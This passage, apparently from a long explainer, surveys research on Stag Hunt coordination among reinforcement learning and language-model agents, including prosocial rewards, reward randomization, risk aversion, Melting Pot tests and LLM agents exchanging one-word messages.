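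Clark and colleagues proposed an experiment to help identify what people respond to in a promise. It would replace the message "I intend to choose stag" with "I want you to choose stag". On Aumann's analysis, the two messages give the partner exactly the same information in Game II. If only the first led more people to hunt stag, the reason would have to be that some of them care about keeping their word, or expect others to.

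## Reinforcement learners: why they settle for the safe option and what moves them

The volunteers in Manchester and Barcelona could read the payoffs before they chose, but a reinforcement learner usually has to discover them by trial and error. It is a program with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and at first it acts almost at random. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that brought more reward than usual become more likely. Most of the programs below use a policy gradient method, which estimates what small change to the policy would raise the average reward fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process many thousands of times. When two such programs learn together, each normally treats the other as part of its surroundings and does not take into account that its partner is learning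 too.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, built a Stag Hunt for reinforcement learners. Two agents move one square at a time on a 5 × 5 grid that also contains a stag and two plants. An agent that steps on a plant gets 1 point, and the plant reappears somewhere else. If both agents step on the stag at the same time, each gets 5 points. An agent that meets the stag alone loses g points, a penalty the experimenters can vary. The stag always moves towards the nearest agent, but it never catches one that keeps moving away.

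The plants are the safe solo option and the stag is the joint task. Each agent picks one of four moves at a time, so hunting takes a series of moves that brings both agents to the stag at the same time. A pair may fail to hunt because each agent does better by avoiding the stag as long as its partner avoids it too, or because neither has learned how to hunt.

### The slide to hare

Early in training, both agents wander almost at random. The stag heads for whichever is closer, so an agent often meets it while its partner is somewhere else, and loses points. Plants give 1 point wherever the partner is, so each agent learns to avoid the stag. As each avoids it more, the other is less likely to have company when it meets the stag, which makes hunting an even worse choice than it was at the start. Eventually neither goes near the stag, and neither gets any evidence that hunting together is worthwhile.

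The two software agents from the first section, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, are a numerical example of the same process. If an agent's partner chooses stag with probability p, stag earns the agent 3p − 2 more than hare on average. A policy gradient learner changes its own probability of choosing stag in proportion to this difference, raising it when the difference is positive and lowering it when the difference is negative.

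Suppose the first agent starts at 0.8 and the second at 0.4, and each changes its probability by a tenth of the difference. The second agent is well below the threshold of 2/3, so the first drops to 0.72. The first started above it, so the second rises, but only to 0.44. After another step they are at 0.65 and 0.46. Both are now below 2/3, so both keep falling.

When two agents adjust at the same speed like this, they end up hunting stag if their average starting probability of hunting stag is above 2/3, and hare if it is below. A pair that starts near even odds therefore always ends up hunting hare. If each starting probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average is above 2/3 in two cases out of nine, or 22%. This share is the pair's basin of attraction for stag, and it is smaller than the one third given earlier for a single player's beliefs because here both agents'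 starting points matter.

Peysakhovich and Lerer describe the process in terms of beliefs and reach a similar conclusion. If both agents' confidence in each other starts above a threshold, each hunts, sees the other hunt, and becomes more confident. If both start below it, their confidence falls. If only one starts above it, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

### Small shocks over a very long time

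A population could in principle escape from hare by accident. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied what happens when players usually choose the best response to what the population is doing but occasionally do something else. Either equilibrium can then give way to the other if enough players deviate at once. As the chance of a deviation gets very small, the population spends nearly all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium. (Peysakhovich and Lerer cite this result, but the footnote where they do so accidentally swaps the two conditions for risk dominance.)

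If 30 agents with a trust threshold of 2/3 all hunt stag, about 10 have to switch to hare at the same time before hare becomes the best response for the rest. If they all hunt hare, about 20 have to switch to stag before stag becomes the best response. With a 1% chance that each agent deviates in a given round, 10 simultaneous deviations are roughly 10²⁰ times as likely as 20, so accidental switches end joint hunting far more often than they start it.

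But even the more frequent shift is very rare. In this example, about four trillion rounds would pass before an accident large enough to upset a population of stag hunters. The result is therefore more useful for judging which equilibrium is more fragile than for predicting what a group of agents will do within a training run. Over any realistic period, the 30 agents would stay at whichever equilibrium they reached early in learning. With only two agents, accidents matter much sooner, because one agent's deviation is enough to make hare the other's best response.

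### How large a penalty it takes

Weihs, Salvador and colleagues (2020), in *AllenAct*, repeated the grid-world hunt to demonstrate their software for training agents. They trained the agents for about 67,000 episodes of 45 moves each, with five separate training runs for each penalty, and then tested them over 1,000 episodes. The agents learned to hunt the stag together at penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, but collected plants at a penalty of 3.

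The trust threshold doesn't strictly apply to a game with so many moves, but a rough version treats each encounter as a single choice in which a plant is worth 1, a shared stag is worth 5 and meeting a stag alone incurs the penalty.

| Penalty for meeting the stag alone | Rough trust threshold | What the agents learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | Hunt the stag |
| 1 | 0.33 | Hunt the stag |
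| 2 | 0.43 | Hunt the stag |
| 3 | 0.50 | Collect plants |

The agents switched to hare just as it stopped being the worse choice against a partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare. I wouldn't read much into the exact match, since the calculation ignores travel time, but the theory does predict a switch in this direction. With the switch, the average reward fell from about 125 at a penalty of 0.5 to 57 at a penalty of 3. The agents could still have hunted stag together at the higher penalty, and a pair that always arrived together would never have incurred it.

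Two features of the replication may have made hunting easier. The stag covered a block of four squares instead of one, and the two agents shared all but the final layer of a neural network. A change that made one agent hunt more would often have made the other hunt more too. Agents that learn separately might give up on the stag at a lower penalty.

### Giving an agent a share of its partner's reward

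Peysakhovich and Lerer tried to prevent the slide toward the safe option by changing the reward an agent learns from. Their "prosocial" agent learns from (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. It is an ordinary selfish learner at α = 0 and weighs both rewards equally at α = 1/2, which leads to the same choices as adding them up.

With the software agents' payoffs, an agent that values the sum faces this table:

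| | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent chooses stag | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Agent chooses hare | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The agent now loses only 1 by choosing stag alone, because its partner still gets 3 from bug fixes. It loses 5 by choosing hare when its partner has chosen stag, because doing so ruins the partner's work. The trust threshold falls from 2/3 to 1 / (5 + 1), or 1/6.

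In the notation used here, Peysakhovich and Lerer's general formula is

q* = ((P − S) − α(T − S)) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The threshold falls steadily as α rises. In the software example, it reaches zero at α = 2/3. Above that value, the agent chooses stag whatever its partner does.

A single prosocial agent can be enough to bring both agents to stag, even though its selfish partner's threshold is still 2/3. Suppose both agents start with a 0.5 probability of choosing stag, the step size is the same as before, and only the first agent values the sum of the two rewards. The partner's probability is well above the first agent's threshold of 1/6, so the first agent's probability of choosing stag jumps to 0.70, while the selfish partner's drops to 0.45. But the partner now faces an agent that chooses stag more than two thirds of the time, so stag gives it a higher expected reward and its probability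 starts to rise. Both end up choosing stag and get 4 each, where two selfish learners would have ended up with 2 each, so the prosocial agent is better off even by its own reward alone.

An agent that values the sum of both payoffs may still learn to choose hare if its partner initially chooses stag less than a sixth of the time. Peysakhovich and Lerer show that a large enough weight α on the partner's payoff prevents this in a Stag Hunt, but they avoided values above 1/2 in their experiments. An agent that cares mostly about its partner may learn to do things that harm itself and reduce the total payoff.

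In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where T is 5, the same change goes badly. An agent that values the sum of both payoffs gets 8 rather than 5 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 5 rather than 4 by cooperating with a defector, so it learns to cooperate whatever its partner does. The selfish partner then gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, so it learns to defect. The prosocial agent ends up with 0, less than the 2 it would get if both defected. In the Stag Hunt, its willingness to go first gives a selfish partner a reason to join in, but here the partner can exploit it. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn about this and suggest agents that cooperate only if their partner does. They also point out that even in a Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent does worse than a selfish one if its partner can't learn to hunt.

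### When one prosocial agent is enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the idea in a simple payoff table. Hunting together earned a reward of 2, foraging always earned 1, and they varied the loss from hunting alone. One prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, though neither arrangement guaranteed success.

They then tried groups of five, in which each agent chose once per round and played that choice against everyone it was connected to. One network was a star, with four outer agents connected only to a fifth in the middle. Making the middle agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag. When all five were connected to each other, one prosocial agent had little effect, because it was only one of every other agent's four partners.

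Five agents also played the effort game that van Huyck and colleagues had used with people, in which each player's effort reduces its own reward and the lowest effort in the group determines the return. The agents still coordinated poorly on the best outcome when all five were prosocial and the return was high. A likely reason is that when everyone's effort is low, one agent raising its own doesn't change the lowest effort, so the others gain nothing. Caring about their rewards therefore gives that agent no additional reason to go first.

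The results also varied among games that took many moves. In Harvest, plants grow on a similar grid. An agent that picks a young plant gets 1 point, but picking a mature plant gives each agent 2 points. Both do better by waiting for plants to mature, but the partner may take them early. Having one prosocial agent helped in this game. Agents that move at random will pick some mature plants by accident, and once one agent has learned to wait, its partner can easily learn to wait too.

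Making only one agent prosocial made little difference in the grid-world Stag Hunt. During early exploration, the stag usually meets the agent it is chasing while that agent's partner is elsewhere. Even an agent that values its partner's reward learns to avoid the stag if meeting it only ever brings a penalty. Two prosocial agents did better because each had a reason to join the other and prevent its loss. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it because they rarely reached it together by chance.

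So lowering the threshold is enough only if the agents happen to complete the joint task often enough to learn its reward. In two further games, agents could learn to cooperate gradually, for two steps, then three, and so on. In Escalation, a square lights up, both agents get 1 point for stepping on it together, and a neighbouring square lights up next. When one agent breaks the streak, the other receives a penalty that grows with the streak's length. Peysakhovich and Lerer also adapted the Atari game Pong so that both players scored each time either returned the ball. In both games, the agents' results changed smoothly with the size of the penalty and the number of prosocial agents.

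### Training on the wrong rewards on purpose

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) began *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* by calculating how unlikely selfish learners are to learn to hunt the stag together. They used a Stag Hunt in which R is 4, T is 3 and P is 1, and varied the payoff for hunting the stag alone from −5 to −100.

Their theorem defines ε as the cost of wrongly choosing hare divided by the cost of wrongly choosing stag, so that R − T = ε(P − S), with ε between 0 and 1. If each agent's starting probability of choosing stag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that policy gradient learning ends at stag is at most

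(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

The trust threshold q* equals 1 / (1 + ε). The expression equals 1 − q*², which is the chance that at least one of the two agents starts above the threshold. If neither does, both settle for the safe option.

The limit is loose because one agent above the threshold is often not enough. If both agents adjust at the same speed and q* is at least one half, the rule about their average gives an exact figure of 2(1 − q*)².

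| Payoff for hunting alone | Trust threshold | Upper limit from the theorem | Chance if both adjust at the same speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0.86 | 27% | 4% |
| −20 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.98 | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues trained agents ten times on each of these games with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. The agents rarely learned to hunt stag, and did so less often as the loss grew.

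Restarting training from different random policies is a slow way to get agents to hunt stag. Tang and colleagues instead changed the rewards. An agent that hardly ever learns to hunt stag in the true game may learn it easily in a different one, and can then carry that behaviour back to the true game. For the payoff table, they drew all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1, trained a pair of agents on them, and tested the pair on the true payoffs. In one random game out of four, stag gives a higher payoff than hare whatever the partner does, so the agents learn to choose it from any starting point.

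The second theorem shows that the probability of at least one of N such attempts producing a pair that hunts stag together is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. This is at least 92% for five attempts and at least 99% for ten. The size of the loss in the true game doesn't affect this probability, because the agents don't experience that loss while learning to hunt.

For larger games, Tang and colleagues wrote the reward as a list of weights on a few events. In Monster-Hunt, their version of the grid-world hunt, an agent gets 5 for catching a monster together with its partner, 2 for eating an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone. The procedure then has four steps:

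1. Draw several new sets of weights at random.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each set.
3. Test every pair in the original game, with the true weights, and keep the best.
4. Train that pair further on the true weights.

The last step checks whether agents keep hunting together once the penalty returns. They might stop if they cooperated only because the altered rewards had removed it. But if joint hunting is an equilibrium of the true game, they have no reason to stop, and further practice can improve their technique.

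In Monster-Hunt, one useful set of weights gave a reward of 5 for a joint catch, nothing for apples and 2 for meeting the monster alone, which had previously carried a penalty. Agents trained on these weights often learned to go to a corner together and wait for the monster. Sometimes they learned a better method, meeting first and then walking towards it side by side. After further training on the true rewards, the procedure always arrived at the better method. It earned clearly more reward than six alternatives, including ordinary policy gradient, a version with shared rewards, and several methods that reward agents for trying unfamiliar things. In Escalation, removing the penalty for a broken streak was enough, without further training.

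Altering the rewards in training produces many kinds of behaviour, including terrible ones, so agents must then be tested on the true rewards. In one ten-round Stag Hunt, where hunting stag alone had a payoff of −50, ordinary training led both agents to hunt hare throughout, for a combined total of 20 points. Agents trained on a game that gave 4 points for hunting stag together and none for any other outcome scored about 75 in the true game, out of a possible 80. But agents trained on a game that rewarded them for making different choices scored −470.

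### A game where partners can eat each other

Tang and colleagues also used a two-agent version of the online game Agar.io, where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can catch small, fast prey more easily than one can, by surrounding it. But they must stay close to do this, which lets the larger agent eat its partner for an immediate bonus. This adds something like greed to the fear in a Stag Hunt, at least in the short run. An agent that loses mass also loses points in the standard version, but not in the "aggressive" version. The table shows the average reward per agent over three training runs.

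| Training method | Standard version | Aggressive version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Best of several ordinary runs in parallel | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Best altered rewards | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Best altered rewards, then true rewards | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In the standard version, the evidence for the method is weaker than the first row suggests. Running ordinary training several times and keeping the best pair did about as well as altering the rewards, and that pair hunted together about as often as the final pair.

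In the aggressive version, the gap is large, but not all of it comes from joint hunting. An agent scores when it eats part of its partner, and the partner loses nothing, so the best pairs learned to pass mass back and forth and collect a bonus each time. They also hunted together about twice per game, while ordinary learners almost never did.

When the agents shared rewards fully in the aggressive version, the smaller one hardly hunted and waited in a corner for the larger one to eat it. The pair's reward was only 4.6, lower than when each agent learned from its own reward but got no bonus for eating the other. In a Stag Hunt with two options, valuing a partner's reward can only favour the joint task, but when agents have more options, it can also favour other ways of benefiting the partner.

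### Learning whom to hunt with

An agent that has learned to hunt stag with one partner may keep hunting stag with a partner that doesn't. Tang and colleagues tried to train an agent that would adjust, by having it play with several partners trained on altered rewards. The agent could not see which partner it had and had to infer this from the partner's moves. They then tested it against four simple programs in the ten-round Stag Hunt.

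| Partner's rule | Rounds in which the agent chose stag, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Always stag | 9.3 |
| Stag first, then copy the agent's last move | 7.3 |
| Choose at random | 5.4 |
| Always hare | 3.6 |

Tang and colleagues regard this as successful adaptation, and the agent did choose stag more often with partners that hunted. But with a payoff of −50 for hunting alone, stag is worth choosing only if the partner is at least 98% likely to choose it too. The agent could see after one round that a partner had chosen hare, yet it hunted alone in more than 30% of rounds against a partner that never hunted. It also chose stag about half the time against a random partner, when it should have stopped hunting altogether. The results varied widely between training runs, so some runs may have produced a much more careful agent than the average suggests.

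### What stag hunters lose when a partner errs

All of this work from 2017 to 2021 aimed to get more agents to hunt the stag. Later research focuses more on what happens to those agents if something goes wrong. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion. Each agent evaluates its options as if its partner might behave somewhat worse than expected. It then chooses with some randomness, favouring better options without always picking the best.

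One study adapted a Stag Hunt from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of agents. Two agents on a 9 × 9 grid each pick up a stag or a hare, then meet to collect their payoffs. If both carry stags, each gets 4. An agent carrying a hare always gets 2, and an agent carrying a stag gets 0 if its partner carries a hare. Hares lie near the starting points and stags in the corners.

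These payoffs put the trust threshold at exactly 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant by the usual definition, although Gonzales and colleagues apply the term to hare. Risk aversion breaks the tie. Under the measure of risk that they use in their theory, with a parameter τ that increases with risk aversion, an agent prefers stag only if its partner's probability of choosing stag is at least

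1 / (1 + e^(−2τ)).

An agent with τ = 0 needs 50% confidence, one with τ = 1 needs 88%, and one with τ = 2 needs 98%.

The experiments followed this pattern. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 points per episode between them. The most risk-averse pairs settled on hare and earned about 20. Agents trained by two methods without risk aversion also hunted stag. (In the experiments the numbering of τ runs the other way, with low values for the most cautious agents. That makes it hard to match particular settings to the formula, but it doesn't affect a comparison between pairs that hunt stag and pairs that hunt hare.)

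Gonzales and colleagues then made one partner unreliable. With some probability at each step, it took a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, instead of following its trained policy. As these errors became more frequent, pairs that hunted stag lost a large share of their reward, while pairs that hunted hare kept most of theirs.

That comparison supports caution less than it seems to, because it measures each pair's loss against that pair's own error-free reward. A stag pair that starts at 60 could lose half its reward and still have 30, more than a hare pair that loses nothing from its 20. Stag hunting becomes the worse choice only after it loses about two thirds of its reward. The errors also differ from a partner's decision to hunt hare, since a partner that keeps walking into a wall may fail to reach the corner where the stags are. And each setting had only one training run, so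 luck could account for some of the difference.

Cautious agents can sometimes still earn the joint reward. Gonzales and colleagues repeated the experiment in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare soup in a small kitchen. When nobody made errors, risk-averse pairs earned about as much as other pairs. When a partner erred 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their reward, while the least risk-averse agents and those trained without risk aversion kept less than 40%.

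### Loss aversion and what an agent is used to

A risk-averse agent values all payoffs on a single scale. A loss-averse agent compares them with a reference point, such as what it usually gets, and gives more weight to falling short of that point than to exceeding it by the same amount. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated loss-averse learners as stand-ins for people and matched them with ordinary reward-maximising learners in a range of two-player games. Some combinations behaved almost exactly like ordinary learners, and others differed in ways the researchers had not expected.

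Their model comes from prospect theory, an account of human choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A gain of x above the reference point is worth x^0.88, and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. Applying these values to the software agents' payoffs gives a different trust threshold for each reference point:

| Reference point | Trust threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 0, the payoff for choosing stag alone | 0.71 |
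| 2, the payoff when both choose hare | 0.83 |
| 4, the payoff when both choose stag | 0.61 |

An ordinary learner needs a confidence of 0.67 before it will try a joint rewrite. An agent used to getting 2 needs more, because it sees a failed rewrite as a loss and a successful one as a gain. An agent used to getting 4 sees even the safe option as a loss, so it needs less confidence to try the joint rewrite, which is the only way to get back to 4.

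These figures leave out another part of the model, which gives extra weight to unlikely outcomes. With the values Waldner and colleagues list as typical, a 10% chance of a loss counts as about 17%. This weighting would make an agent warier of a partner that is reliable but not perfect.

Waldner and colleagues also study reference points that change with experience. If an agent's reference point follows its recent rewards, loss aversion should make both equilibria harder to leave. A pair that has been fixing bugs becomes more reluctant to try the rewrite, while a pair that has been working together becomes more willing to continue after a failure, at least until repeated failures lower the agents' reference points.

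## Melting Pot: cooperating with unfamiliar partners

Two reinforcement learners that hunt stag together after training may have learned only to work with each other, and their training reward doesn't show what either would do with a stranger. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) introduced more than 80 tests of how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. The paper gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to cope both with unfamiliar drivers and with traffic in which every other car drives exactly as they do.

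Each test combines a game with a background population of bots, which are agents that the researchers trained in advance and kept back. Other researchers can train their own agents on the game for as long as they like, but those agents don't meet the bots until the test. The policies of the agents under test are fixed by then, though they can still respond to earlier events in the same episode. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the bots' rewards.

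### Stag Hunt in the Matrix

Melting Pot's version of the Stag Hunt has eight players, who move around a map where green resources stand for stag and red ones for hare. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the agents see the map as images. Play goes like this:

1. A player picks up resources. The share of green among them is its commitment to stag, so three green and one red make it 75% stag.
2. Any player can fire a beam at another, which starts an encounter between those two.
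3. Each gets the average payoff it would earn if both chose stag with a probability equal to their green share.
4. The player with the lower payoff leaves the game for 200 steps. If the payoffs are equal, the one that fired stays.
5. Both lose what they have collected and have to start again.

The payoffs are the ones in Gonzales and colleagues' adaptation (R = 4, S = 0 and T = P = 2), so the trust threshold is again one half. If a player's green share is s and its partner's is p, the player earns 4sp + 2(1 − s). More green pays off if the partner is more than half green. A mixed collection is a hedge:

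| Player's green share | Payoff if partner is all green | Payoff if partner is all red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 |
| 0% | 2 | 2 |

A player can see nine rows ahead and five columns to either side. It can't see other players' inventories, but it can watch what they pick up and collect the same. The volunteers in the human experiments had to choose without such clues.

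The rule that the lower earner in an encounter must leave the game makes stag riskier than the payoffs suggest. The player with more red always earns more, so a lone stag hunter gets nothing and also misses a fifth of the episode. The rule can also remove a player when both want stag. If one has only green resources and the other has nine green and one red, they earn 3.6 and 3.8, and the all-green player has to leave. In practice, stag was probably the better choice only if a player was more than 50% confident that its partner would also hunt stag.

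### Why a fixed habit fails

Leibo and colleagues tested agents with three kinds of bots. In one test, a single agent joins seven bots that hunt stag, and it should hunt stag too. In another, it joins seven bots that hunt hare. One agent can't change what the bots hunt, so it should also hunt hare.

In the remaining test with bots, two agents join six "grim reciprocators". These follow the Trigger strategy from the first section, except that once any partner plays hare, a reciprocator plays hare with everybody until the episode ends. If its next partner is another reciprocator, that one also switches to hare, so a single hare choice can spread through the group.

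Ignoring the time players spend out of the game, an agent with pure collections would earn the following per encounter:

| Bots | Always stag | Always hare | Match the bots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunters | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Hare hunters | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Grim reciprocators | 4 | 2 | 4 |

An agent that always hunts hare never gets more than 2 and turns willing partners into hare hunters. Always hunting stag earns nothing when the partners are hare hunters. Only an agent that responds to its partners does well in every row. But the average across rows is a weaker test, because stag is the right choice in two of the three rows. An agent that always hunts stag averages 2.67 per encounter, 80% of the 3.33 that an agent that always chose correctly would get.

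The reciprocators also punish an agent that tries hare to see what happens. It can lose the chance of a shared stag for the rest of the episode, whereas it would lose only 2 points, once, among unconditional stag hunters.

In a final test without bots, all eight players are copies of one trained agent. Agents that tend to play stag should do better here, as long as they don't collect more green resources than they need, which would leave too few for the others.

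### What the trained agents scored

Leibo and colleagues tested two general-purpose learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and a third, OPRE, designed for games with several agents. They trained a selfish version of each and a version in which all players shared their rewards, as in the work on prosocial agents described earlier. For comparison, they also ran an agent that moved at random and an "exploiter" that could train directly against the test bots.

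| Average reward per tested agent | With training partners | With stag hunters | With hare hunters | With grim reciprocators | With copies of itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A3C, selfish | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 39.3 | 28.5 |
| OPRE, selfish | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 40.4 | 27.2 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 26.8 | 29.8 | 20.8 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| A3C, shared reward | 26.0 | 20.9 | 6.6 | 24.0 | 19.1 |
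| OPRE, shared reward | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 27.7 | 32.1 |
| V-MPO, shared reward | 25.4 | 18.1 | 3.7 | 25.7 | 23.5 |
| Exploiter | – | 65.9 | 54.4 | 53.8 | – |
| Random | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

OPRE with shared rewards did best of all with its training partners, but with hare hunters it earned barely more than an agent moving at random. Leibo and colleagues argue that agents with shared rewards learned only to cooperate because everyone they met in training cooperated too, so they had no practice in recognising a partner that wouldn't.

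This doesn't explain why the same agents also did worse than selfish ones among stag hunters, where cooperating is the recommended choice. They may have taken part in fewer encounters. An agent that shares rewards is also rewarded for other players' encounters, so it has less reason to seek out its own. Leibo and colleagues mention this "lazy agent" problem as a general weakness of shared rewards but don't test whether it was the cause here.

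The selfish agents' higher scores are also hard to interpret, because total reward depends on both an agent's choices and its number of encounters. Selfish A3C earned 34.2 points among stag hunters, equivalent to between eight and nine shared stags or about 17 hares. It could have earned them by hunting only hare, especially since a hare hunter never has to leave the game after meeting a stag hunter. A record of what each agent was carrying at each encounter would show whether it did.

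Each algorithm also had only one training run on this game, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Chance is less likely to explain the results with hare hunters, where all three versions with shared rewards earned less than a third of what their selfish counterparts did.

### Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 250 tests and changed the Stag Hunt. Both players now leave for the same length of time after an encounter, so a lone stag hunter no longer loses more time than its partner. Players also start with one green and one red resource, so neither can commit completely to one option. If each player then picks up five resources of one colour, the payoffs per encounter are roughly R = 3.2, T = 2.2, P = 1.8 and S = 0.8. The trust threshold is still one half.

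The eight-player game now has eight tests. One of them puts three agents among five bots, some of which hunt only stag and others only hare, so it helps to watch the bots and approach the right ones. There is also a two-player game, in which the same pair meets again and again, usually more than 50 times per episode. Its ten tests include these partners:

| Partner's rule | What the agent should do |
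| --- | --- |
| Always stag or always hare, and the agent isn't told which | Find out, then match it |
| Stag until the agent has chosen hare once, then always hare | Always choose stag |
| Copy the agent's last choice, but now and then choose hare anyway | Choose stag and forgive the occasional hare |
| Stag for a while, then hare | Notice the change and switch |
| Hare until the agent punishes it, then copy the agent | Punish it, then cooperate |

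The first choice matters a lot with a partner that never forgives. Under the pure payoffs, an agent that always chooses stag earns 200 points over 50 encounters. If it opens with hare, it gets 2 points for that encounter and at most 2 for each later one, so its total is at most 100. But an agent that is equally unforgiving will do badly with the partner that copies it imperfectly, because a single stray choice of hare can start a long series of retaliation.

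Agents with shared rewards were now among the best on the Stag Hunt, the reverse of the 2021 result. Agapiou and colleagues concluded that to do well across all of Melting Pot, an agent would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the situation. They had changed the rules, the bots and parts of the training since 2021, so the reversal has several possible causes.

The choice of tests may be one of them. In the eight-player game, stag is the better policy in six of the eight tests, including one where three hare hunters join five agents under test. Each agent under test then has four familiar players among the seven others, so if all four hunt stag and encounters are random, stag earns 4 × 4/7, or about 2.3, on average, against 2 for hare. An agent that always hunts stag can therefore get a good average without being able to tell its partners apart.

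### Testing language models with strangers

Researchers have continued to use Melting Pot, though not always to study unfamiliar partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) used six of its games, including the Stag Hunt, training agents on five and testing them on the sixth, so the agents had to handle new payoffs as well as new behaviour. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) tested agents with different personas on three games from version 2.4.0, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not the Stag Hunt.

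LLM agents could have an advantage with strangers, since they don't have to learn each game from scratch. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) gave an LLM agent a separate component for working out other players' goals and beliefs. Part of the motivation was that even OPRE had struggled with new opponents in Melting Pot's version of rock-paper-scissors, where players collect resources as they do in the Stag Hunt.

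*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extended Melting Pot's approach to agents that communicate in ordinary language. Contestants submitted LLM agents, which had to deal with unfamiliar characters in five settings: choosing a pub, haggling, forming a state, collective action by workers, and a reality show. The collective action setting may resemble a Stag Hunt, since a strike usually fails if few workers join.

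### A language model, a stag and two hares

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, used a Stag Hunt to test whether language models could stand in for people when researchers train agents to work with humans. Two hunters share a 5 × 5 grid with a stag and two hares. Instead of the grid, the models saw a short text stating that a stag caught with the other player was worth 5 points and a hare 1, followed by the distances from each hunter to the stag and to the nearest hare. They had to answer with one word, "stag" or "hare".

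In one example, the model's hunter was two squares from a hare and five from the stag, while its partner was two squares from a hare and one from the stag. The model answered "stag". When Justus and Baber added the sentence "You are risk averse", it answered "hare".

The researchers compared the models' answers for 15 layouts, and those of 30 people who knew little game theory, with the choices of two judges who knew the subject. Their main measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

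| | Answers that matched the judges, out of 150 | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 120 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 119 | 0.58 |
| People | 79 | 0.07 |

The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered "stag" in most cases, whether or not the judges had. It identified only 10% of the cases where they chose hare.

The two larger models matched the judges fairly well, but the people in the study hardly agreed with the judges, so a model that does is not behaving like the average participant. The judges' answers weren't necessarily correct either, because the distances are only indirect evidence of what the partner will do. Justus and Baber acknowledge that such a simplified description may favour models that apply a fixed rule to the distances.

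The models changed their behaviour when told they were risk-averse or risk-seeking, so researchers can use such instructions to produce a wider range of teammates. But a model that chooses hare because it was told to be cautious hasn't learned anything about its partner.

In a last experiment, the two larger models moved a hunter around the grid one step at a time. Justus and Baber compared the models' paths by eye with those of ten people, and many looked similar. The partner followed a script, which the paper describes as favouring hare by 70 to 30 in one place and as preferring stag in another. The payoff table also probably has two numbers swapped, since it gives 1 point to a lone stag hunter and none to the partner who takes a hare.

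If a lone stag hunter gets nothing, the trust threshold is only 0.2. Ignoring the time it takes to reach each animal, choosing stag would then earn an average of 1.5 points, compared with 1 for a hare, even with a partner that chose stag only 30% of the time. Heading for the stag was the better choice with either version of the partner, so the paths can't show whether the models would have stopped trusting a partner that never joined them at the stag.

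## Language models with a one-word message

The language models in Justus and Baber's study had to guess a partner's choice from a few distances on a grid. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) gave LLM agents a more direct clue, a single word from every other player before each choice.

Their Stag Hunt has four players. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0 and the hare hunters get 3 each. The four-agent example in the first section has the same payoffs, and an agent there needed about 67% confidence in each of the others.

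The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Some groups of four had one agent from each of these model families, and others had two agents from each of two families. Every agent was instructed to maximise its own score and was given the payoffs and a list of everyone's choices in earlier rounds. Each agent wrote out its reasoning before choosing. In the version with messages, each agent first broadcast any one word, which was non-binding, and everyone saw all four words before choosing. Groups played three rounds, although the prompt for the version without messages gave the number as ten.

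| Group | Stag choices without messages | Stag choices with messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent from each family | 0% | 48.3% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 50.0% |

A group loses the stag if even one member chooses hare, so on these figures the mixed groups with messages caught it in at most 48.3% of rounds.

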